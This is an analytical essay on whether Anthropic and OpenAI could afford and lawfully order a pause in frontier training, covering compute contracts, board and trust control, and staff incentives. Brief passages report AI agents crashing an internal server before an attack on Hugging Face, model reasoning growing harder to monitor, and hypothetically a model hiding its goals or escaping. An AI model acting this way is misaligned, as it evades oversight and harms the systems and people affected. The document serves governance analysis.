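Training frontier models costs far more than a new lab can earn, so the lab needs outside money. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, more than six times its total revenue since the start of 2023. Investors put in such sums because they expect much higher revenue later. That revenue depends on models that compare well with rivals', which takes more compute that the lab has to order years ahead.

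Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little computing capacity, and that its revenue might not cover the bills if it ordered too much, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile. This gives it some protection against disappointing sales, but even that scenario presumably assumes that Anthropic keeps releasing new models.

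Anthropic's compute orders have been worthwhile so far. Its annual revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Compute costs grew more slowly. The 2025 figure below comes from Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, and the figure for the first half of 2026 comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

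| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | $10.56 |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | $1.60 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under $0.60 |

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic had committed in advance to much of this computing capacity, at a cost that did not vary with demand. Extra sales therefore added more to revenue than to costs. If sales fell, the company would still owe many of the same bills.

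In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent only 48 cents on compute per dollar of revenue (Parekh 2026, *AI*) and made an operating profit of $974 million. In the third quarter it lost $567 million. The company mainly blamed $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A lab could keep its freedom to stop by renting all its compute for a few months at a time, but it would pay that premium on all of it, and rivals with long contracts could undercut it.

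### What the labs have promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's future payments range from $417 billion to more than $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. The lowest figure is from *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), published the day the prospectus came out.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $417 billion | Future leases of compute and infrastructure, according to Hoffman and colleagues. Huxiu describes it as leases and purchases together, without another $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's chips |
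| $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases from the main suppliers (Kahn) |
| $530 billion | The largest computing contracts plus equipment leases involving the chip company Broadcom, over eight to ten years (Huxiu) |
| $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases (Kahn) |
| About $800 billion | Commitments to all the compute partners that the October prospectus named (Parekh) |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November, mostly for compute (EconoTimes) |

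The last total is the most complete, but Anthropic may never have to pay some of it. A slightly earlier amendment put the total at $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that was for arrangements with termination rights or unmet conditions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The analyst Nick Patience gives two examples. Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a deadline, and up to $44.6 billion of business with another supplier, Nscale, depends on financing that is not yet in place. But Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that the total excludes because they have no fixed price.

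Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are easier to leave than their size suggests. Kahn's figures imply that they total about $120 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *Anthropic, Amended* that either side can end them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are much firmer. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes those three at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it.

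The payments are also very uneven. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Its payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that until 2045. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company told investors that to pay these bills, "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

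Most of this money will go toward building things that other companies own. Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Its suppliers borrow against those commitments. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a planned deal that would raise about $36 billion of debt for a separate company to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic wanted to stop, it might have to bargain with lenders as well as suppliers.

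OpenAI has no public prospectus, so outsiders know less about its obligations. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year. In February 2026 the company told investors it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. OpenAI did not say how much of this planned spending was contractually binding, but it includes very large orders, such as the $250 billion of cloud services it had promised to buy from Microsoft. OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $5.7 billion, and its operating loss was 122% of that, or about $7 billion, according to a press report that Augment relays. If those figures are right, OpenAI was depending on new investment even without a halt. Anthropic's operating loss that quarter was about $1.7 billion, or 35% of its revenue.

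### What a one-year halt would cost

If Huxiu's $530 billion were spread evenly over eight to ten years, Anthropic would pay between $53 billion and $66 billion a year. The company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its second-quarter revenue ran at an annual rate of $46 billion. An even spread doesn't reflect the rise in payments after 2027, and the November amendment gives an actual figure for the first year.

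Suppose Anthropic had halted at the start of October 2026 for one year. It would have owed $70.7 billion for compute. Its other cash costs, such as salaries, run at very roughly $18 billion a year. (That is what remains of third-quarter revenue after taking out the compute bill and the company's adjusted profit, multiplied by four.) The total is about $89 billion. How much of that would come out of savings depends on sales:

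| Case | Revenue | Bills | Cash used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops, sales hold at the third quarter's pace | $68 billion | $89 billion | $21 billion |
| Training stops, sales average half that pace | $34 billion | $89 billion | $55 billion |
| Training and sales both stop | 0 | $89 billion | $89 billion |

Anthropic could have paid for any of these from the cash it had in June, though the last would have used up two-thirds of it. Its share listing has since raised $91.6 billion before fees, after the banks that ran it used their option to buy extra shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had also bought $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. With the cash from June, that makes about $249 billion, ignoring fees and anything else Anthropic has spent or raised since then. It could go a year without revenue and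 still have $160 billion. A second year without revenue would cost about $135 billion, because compute bills would be larger, and leave it with $25 billion.

The estimate leaves out several ways to save money. Anthropic could cancel the SpaceX contracts, which cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, though it could not exit both before the end of May 2027. It could also rent out idle chips. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion of the $8.9 billion spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, so perhaps three-quarters of the capacity went to research and other uses. If Anthropic stopped training and rented out three-quarters of its compute at half what it pays, it would recover about $26 billion, which is more than the shortfall in the first case.

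A lab that paused could probably have rented out its chips easily in late 2026. Anthropic was paying a premium for compute at short notice, and a November survey that Patience cites found that usage limits had recently slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude. But renting chips to rival labs would defeat much of the purpose of a pause. A lab that paused to make its models safer would also want some of the chips for safety research.

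Sales are harder to predict because about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. At the end of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn. It is now trying to move large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments. These would make its income safer during a pause in training, but would also make it harder to stop sales, since Anthropic would owe those customers a service.

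Some evidence from the summer of 2026 suggests that customers do not all leave a lab as soon as a better model appears. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's for part of that summer. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% in the third quarter, after rising 144% in the second (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A year without new models would be a much harder test, because on the four-month doubling trend, rivals' models would by then handle tasks eight times as long.

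A pause should therefore be much cheaper if other labs pause too. In a coordinated slowdown, customers would have no better model to move to, so sales might hold up as in the first case. If Anthropic paused alone, the second case would be a better guide, and even that may be optimistic. The two cases differ by $34 billion for a single year, which gives a lab a strong financial reason to prefer an agreement to pausing alone. But if every leading lab stopped training at once, they would all have idle chips to rent out, and the rental price would fall.

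The largest loss from a halt would be a fall in Anthropic's market value. At the offering price, the company was worth $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Investors paid that price because they expect many years of growth. If a halt made them cut their estimate of the company's value by a quarter, shareholders, including employees, would lose $375 billion, about four times what Anthropic would spend in the most expensive case. Anthropic would not have to pay anyone for that loss, but it would find it harder to raise money for the larger bills after 2027.

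The timing of a halt also matters. If a warning came in 2028, Anthropic's annual compute bills would be about two-thirds higher than in the first year. If its revenue had doubled by then, it could stop training and cover its costs as long as customers stayed. But if it had ordered more compute in the meantime, as Mowshowitz expects it will need to, it would again depend on growth that a halt might prevent.

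### Whether money also buys freedom

Profits and savings can also make it easier for a lab to stop. OpenAI's investors in 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not restructure in time. People who buy ordinary shares in Anthropic can sell them to someone else, but they cannot ask Anthropic for their money back. The company's listing therefore gave it enough cash to survive a halt that might have ruined it a few years earlier. Anthropic's operations also brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, so it was not relying on new investment to pay its staff.

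However, much of this money is already promised to suppliers. The $249 billion would cover a little over half of what Anthropic owes by the end of 2030. If the company halts, it can spend its savings on unused computers, but once the savings run out it would need new revenue or new investors to pay the remaining bills. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he is right, many of its new shareholders may not expect it to spend their money on unused computers.

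Some of those shareholders are also suppliers. Anthropic says its non-voting shares are held mainly by strategic business partners, and the companies in the private sale received such shares. A supplier that owns part of a lab has a reason to accept late payment rather than force the lab into bankruptcy. But Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and might gain more from winning Anthropic's customers than it would lose on its shares.

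Anthropic once accepted a serious commercial risk on principle. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which had given it a contract worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it several billion dollars in revenue that year. Nolan reported that Anthropic's prospectus still listed the Pentagon among its risks in October.

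Anthropic's refusal supports the view that money gives a lab freedom. Losing several billion dollars was a serious threat to a company whose 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, but Anthropic had raised $30 billion only two weeks earlier. A lab that needed the government's business to survive might have given in. The refusal is also evidence against the idea that a company with investors will always take the most profitable legal course.

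Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic much less than it had feared. Its revenue more than doubled between the first quarter and the second, to $11.6 billion, and the publicity helped make Claude the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Nobody knows how much faster the company would have grown without the dispute. The military was also still free to use other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, though it said the agreement included similar limits.

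Refusing one customer is much easier than halting. Anthropic's military contract was worth at most $200 million, and the company could make up for the lost sales by selling to others, while it kept training better models to sell to them. It couldn't recover that way during a one-year halt, and by the estimates above it could use between $21 billion and $89 billion of its cash.

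## Who could legally order a lab to stop?

Anthropic has enough cash for a one-year halt, but somebody would still have to order it. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the obvious person is the chief executive, whom the board of directors can overrule or replace. The companies differ in who chooses the directors and in what directors may consider when they vote.

### Whether a costly pause would be lawful

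Both companies are PBCs under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must promote its value for shareholders. They can withdraw a dangerous product, but only if they think this serves the company in the long run. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the controlling owners of the website Craigslist had adopted a scheme to keep eBay from gaining control and changing the site's public-service culture. A Delaware court cancelled the scheme because the owners had not shown that it served shareholders.

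Directors of a public benefit corporation can order a lab to stop without a business reason. They must weigh shareholders' interests, the company's stated public purpose, and the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, as Anthropic explains in its prospectus. Delaware law does not say how much weight each should get.

Courts also rarely second-guess directors. Under the business judgment rule, directors escape personal liability if they act in good faith, with reasonable care and in the company's best interests (Helleringer and Möslein, *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, 2025). Delaware's PBC statute similarly protects directors when they balance interests, provided they are informed and disinterested and their decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board that voted to stop training for a year after studying evidence that its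 newest model was hiding its goals should pass that test easily, even if the share price collapsed. A board that stopped because of a rumour might fail it, as might directors who owned a large stake in a rival.

According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, only shareholders have recourse if a PBC grossly disregards its mission. To sue in Delaware, they must together own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on an exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million in shares. At the offering price, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough. OpenAI has not listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, worth billions of dollars.

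Shareholders could use this right to sue directors for pausing too long, but also for neglecting the public. A safety group could buy $2 million of Anthropic's shares and bring the second kind of case, but it would face the same lenient test and would be unlikely to win an order to halt. Delaware law therefore lets a board stop but gives almost nobody the means to force it to. This gap is one argument for rules from outside the company. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, stresses the enduring importance of such rules in an article on companies' use of AI.

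### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares. Classes A and N carry a claim on the company's profits, and the other three carry only votes. Lichtenberg (2026) sets out most of the terms in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
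| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choosing and removing four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote. That vote also determines who fills the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. If the founders can't agree, the vote follows the split among Class A shares, so the public in effect decides. Anthropic can sell any number of new shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%. The Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then, each departure concentrates control further, and if only three founders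 were left, two of them could cast a majority of Anthropic's general votes.

The trust has no expiry date. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its five trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. In late October 2026, four were serving: Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. They might still order a halt, but they would probably have to rely on other people's judgement of the technical evidence.

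Amodei could probably order a halt to training himself. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring even the release of a dangerous model to go to the board. Public shareholders could not remove Amodei for ordering a halt. A majority of the board could overrule or dismiss him, and the trust's four directors would be enough for that, so the trust could block a halt as well as start one.

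If the trustees wanted a halt and Amodei did not, they could not order one themselves. As *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes, the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade the four directors they had chosen, or replace them with people who agreed. Those four could then outvote the other three, instruct Amodei to stop, and dismiss him if he refused. The founders could not remove the trust's directors by themselves, but as Mowshowitz reads the rules, the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

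A vacant board seat could also keep the trustees from stopping the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May as of early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei could have defeated a motion to halt even if all three of the trust's directors supported it. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

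The trust gets advance notice of some important decisions, such as a transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If Anthropic tried to cede its lead by handing its work to another project, the trustees could therefore act through their directors before the deal went through.

It has long been hard to tell how secure the trust is. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can go to court if trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust does not, so someone else has to hold that power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of an earlier charter, concluded that most of the shareholders' power over the trust probably lay in the trust agreement, which was not public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*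 objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked.

In June 2026, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried said that a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). He said this before the founders received their special share. Outside investors now have less than half of the general votes. If the supermajority rule counts those votes, investors could not use it without the founders' help. The power to abolish the trust would then have moved from investors to the founders, whom the trust is meant to check.

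### Founder control as a protection and as a danger

Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholder pressure, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. That insulation is also the best argument that founder control preserves the choice to stop. At most listed companies, shareholders who lost money in a halt could elect directors who promised to restart training, but at Anthropic they would need the founders' consent to do so.

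The founders' votes also do not depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. A founder who fulfilled the pledge would stand to lose less money from a halt but would keep the same say in whether to order one.

The objection is that the special share protects the founders equally whether they want to stop or continue. Anthropic's leaders have argued that it would probably be a mistake for the company to pause alone. If they are wrong, a pension fund that wants Anthropic to slow down to avoid a catastrophe cannot outvote them, however many shares it buys. Stokel-Walker notes that the founders also helped select the first trustees. Frazier thought this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence, and he called relying on five individuals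 "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

Most of Anthropic's investors are more likely to resist a halt than to demand one, so taking away their power removes more pressure to race than pressure to stop. Founder control makes it easier for founders to pause if they already want to, but it gives them no reason to want to, and it leaves the trust as the only formal check on founders who don't want to pause.

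### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI has no controlling founders. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI records this power and other promises OpenAI made in return for the state agreeing not to oppose its restructuring. Delaware's attorney general obtained very similar promises.

The Foundation can also dismiss the directors it appoints. So can shareholders with two-thirds of the votes, but Not For Private Gain found that they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on shareholdings in October 2025, investors would need about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation doesn't hold, and they could not reach two-thirds without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the replacements. Investors could punish a director who voted for a halt, but they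 would find it very hard to take over the board.

OpenAI's directors also have a stricter duty than Anthropic's. On safety and security matters, the company's charter must require them to consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A shareholder who sued over profits lost in a safety pause would therefore be objecting that the directors had not considered interests the charter barred them from considering.

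This protection has limits. OpenAI has not said publicly what it counts as a safety or security issue. Halting a model that might help make a biological weapon plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a pause to avoid mass unemployment would. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the duty does not explicitly cover lobbying, so OpenAI's directors may be free to weigh the cost to shareholders as usual when deciding whether to support a law that would bind the company.

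The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even if a model meets OpenAI's own release standards. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings without voting.

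The committee's authority to halt a release is clearer than its authority to halt training. The agreement gives it oversight of "model development and deployment", and a contract is supposed to give it a right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee could reasonably argue that these powers include stopping a training run. But the agreement mentions only releases when it describes the power to halt, and the contract is not public. This uncertainty matters because some of the gravest dangers, such as a model escaping or speeding up AI research, can arise before any release.

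The attorneys general supervise the Foundation because it is a charity. In principle, they could go to court if the Foundation's directors allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons or kept company directors who undermined the mission. But a judge would have to order the halt, and a company can release a model much faster than a court can hear a case. California would bring any dispute under its agreement with OpenAI to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. OpenAI must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights. No attorney general supervises Anthropic's trust in this way.

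The agreement also requires OpenAI to publish its Charter, which contains its old promise to step aside, as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain argued that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it is not there. A rival that was about to build AGI could not sue to make OpenAI help it.

### What the critics found in September 2026

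Eleven months after the restructuring, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed 20 of OpenAI's commitments. The campaign had opposed much of the restructuring, but it judged that OpenAI had kept five of the commitments and presumed that it had kept another eight. It considered three potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission on safety issues, the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources, and the promise of a board with an independent majority. It found that the other four had mixed or unclear evidence or were not yet due.

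The best evidence that the committee has real power is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by asking for more information, and that nobody had pushed back. He did not say how long the delays were or what prompted them, so his testimony shows that the committee can postpone a release, but not that it could keep a profitable model off the market for a year.

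That summer, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test on 27 June, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber tests three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers did not know whether anyone had told the committee about any of this. They found no sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff, and the Foundation still had no chief executive.

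They also complained that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter sat on the company's board too. OpenAI had promised a second Foundation-only director by late October. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, who according to Stokel-Walker attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer. That appears to keep the promise, but a large majority of the Foundation's directors still sit on the company board they oversee.

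The reviewers also noticed that OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in its older, voluntary framework. OpenAI left this promise, its strongest commitment to stop, out of the separate Frontier Governance Framework it had published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalise OpenAI for breaching that newer document.

### Legal power and practical power

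On paper, more people could stop OpenAI against its chief executive's wishes than could stop Anthropic. The Foundation can replace the whole board, and the safety committee can block a release without the agreement of any company director. Anthropic's trustees must act through four directors, and the founders and employees might then overrule the trustees.

In practice, Anthropic's founders may find it easier to stop their company than OpenAI's committee would. Several of them run it, so they see the evidence early and give orders to the people doing the training. A part-time committee relies on managers for information and can't halt an experiment it hasn't heard about. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, also questioned how freely directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards can act, saying it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".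 The Foundation also has a reason to hurry, since it will receive more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

People with an unquestioned legal power may also lose it by using it. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares both labs with Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and in 2021 they decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value within months. In 2022 it gave the Israeli company permanent rights against the directors' wishes, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried sees the same pattern in the failed attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023, which ended with Altman still in place and the directors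 most concerned about safety gone.

Fried prefers Anthropic's structure because the trust's directors know that others can remove them, and he expects them to back off if investors strongly object. That is much more reassuring to investors than to anyone counting on the trust to order a halt, which investors would oppose more strongly than almost anything else. He thinks OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than in 2023 but probably won't do anything drastic soon, because Altman selected the current board.

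Neither case closely resembles a safety pause. Unilever's directors were fighting over a political question that bitterly divided customers, and OpenAI's gave almost no reasons for their actions. Directors with published evidence that a model was dangerous would have a better chance of keeping public support, but they would also need the support of the company's staff. OpenAI's employees defeated their board by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could do the same, and their Class E shares may also let them help overrule the trust.

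## Do staff hold a lab to its course or push it to change?

OpenAI's staff undid a board decision in November 2023 by threatening to leave. As far as outsiders know, employees have never made a frontier lab stop training. This is partly because most employees own shares.

### What employees own

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed, and many will become millionaires when they sell their stock (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If Anthropic halted before then and the share price fell by a quarter, someone with $10 million in shares they could not sell would lose $2.5 million.

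About half of Anthropic's staff have joined a programme for donating shares to charity, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by a long-serving employee and one for each pledged by a newer employee. The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion at $95 a share. The pledges average nearly $9 million per participant, though early employees probably account for much of the total.

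Because of the matching shares, employees who plan to give their money away have more to lose from a halt. Suppose the employee with $10 million pledges half of it, and each pledged share is matched with three more. Charities can then expect $20 million. If the price falls by a quarter, the employee loses $1.25 million on the shares they kept, and the charities lose $5 million. An employee who cares more about preventing malaria than about getting rich may therefore be especially reluctant to see the shares fall.

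Staff are less tied to a company once they have sold their shares in it. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years before resigning, and presumably owned their stock outright by then. From spring 2027, Anthropic's staff will find it easier to support a halt, and easier to leave if the company doesn't halt.

Money should matter much less to someone who thinks that AI could kill everyone and that a halt at their own lab would reduce the danger. Anthropic's leaders have argued that halting alone would not reduce it. An employee who believes them has little reason to demand a halt, whether or not they own shares.

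### Who joins and who leaves

Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that one candidate admitted they were not happy at the thought. Amodei has reportedly worried that high pay makes it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission.

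Candidates can guess which answer the company wants, and some pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching. Suppose half of all candidates would accept a halt and say so. If 80% of the others give the same answer, 56% of those who pass mean it, compared with 83% if 20% of the others do.

Who applies shapes the staff more than interviews do, because people who think nobody should build this technology mostly don't apply. Those who do apply tend to share the founders' view that the race would continue without them. They may sincerely accept that the company should stop if necessary, and still oppose every proposal to stop while other labs continue.

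Resignations can strengthen this effect. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees would support a halt. If 100 of them resign in protest, and 20 of their 100 replacements would support one too, support falls from 30% to 22% without anyone changing their mind. But people who leave one lab may take their caution to another. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and joined Anthropic.

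Staff who want to keep building can also move to another lab. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, and Anthropic was offering base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers in August 2026. A lab that stopped training could keep paying its researchers and put them to work on safety, but some would leave for a lab that was still training. They would have much less reason to leave in a coordinated slowdown, since the other labs would have stopped too.

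### From safety programmes into the labs

Labs also hire people who might otherwise have been their critics. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has long advertised safety jobs at frontier labs, and the research programme MATS pairs newcomers with mentors, some of whom work at those labs. Many people in AI safety consider it a sensible next step for a campaigner to join a lab's policy team, though in most industries the equivalent move would seem like changing sides.

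Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had followed this route, as they recount in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, which examines labs from outside. Mikita Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside organisation, which tests models for deception. Three cases are too few to show how common such moves are.

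Joining a lab gave them access that outsiders lack. Korbak, for example, helped investigate why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. But when an evaluator's employee joins a lab, the evaluator loses an experienced critic, and that person now reports to the lab, must keep its secrets and usually owns shares in it. This conflict of interest is probably greater for policy staff than for technical researchers, because a technical fix often improves the lab's product, while a policy adviser may conclude that the law should restrict their own employer.

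Many worried people remain outside the labs. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. But outsiders are more likely to lack current knowledge of the most capable models, which the labs' recruits have.

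### Does lab money keep critics quiet?

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in November 2026 that some safety groups privately supported criticism of Anthropic but feared that saying so publicly would harm their relationships or funding. He didn't name the groups, so nobody else can check his claim. His own organisation was behind the MisAnthropic Statement, so he had a reason to suggest that it had more support than its signatures showed. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors.

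Safety groups have money at stake. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for a seat on OpenAI's board, and it has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes that include AI safety. Its founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, invested early in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, but how much that stake can fund still depends on Anthropic's success.

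Anthropic employees' pledges and the matching shares could come to $76 billion, more than nine times what Coefficient Giving has ever directed. Pollard reports that non-profits working on causes from global health to animal welfare hope for some of the money, but that the donors' priorities are still uncertain. If only 5% went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.8 billion.

A group might keep quiet even if no donor threatened it. Suppose it thinks it has a 20% chance of receiving $5 million from Anthropic's staff, and that signing a hostile statement would halve that chance. Signing would cost it $500,000 in expected donations and add one name to a list of more than 1,000.

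But this money belongs to thousands of people who will decide separately, and some of them agree with the critics. Effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they will do the most good, lost a major backer when Sam Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder.

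Some safety leaders also criticised Anthropic openly. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark's institute received a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, so it can risk offending other donors. That fits Hendrycks's account, but a group could also have stayed silent because it disagreed with the statement, which accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt to amass power". Someone could regret the loss of the company's promise to pause without believing that accusation.

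Canelakes notes that Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. A group funded this way can press for regulation, but would find it awkward to campaign for its donor to stop developing frontier AI.

### Speaking out

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and posted his reasons online. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

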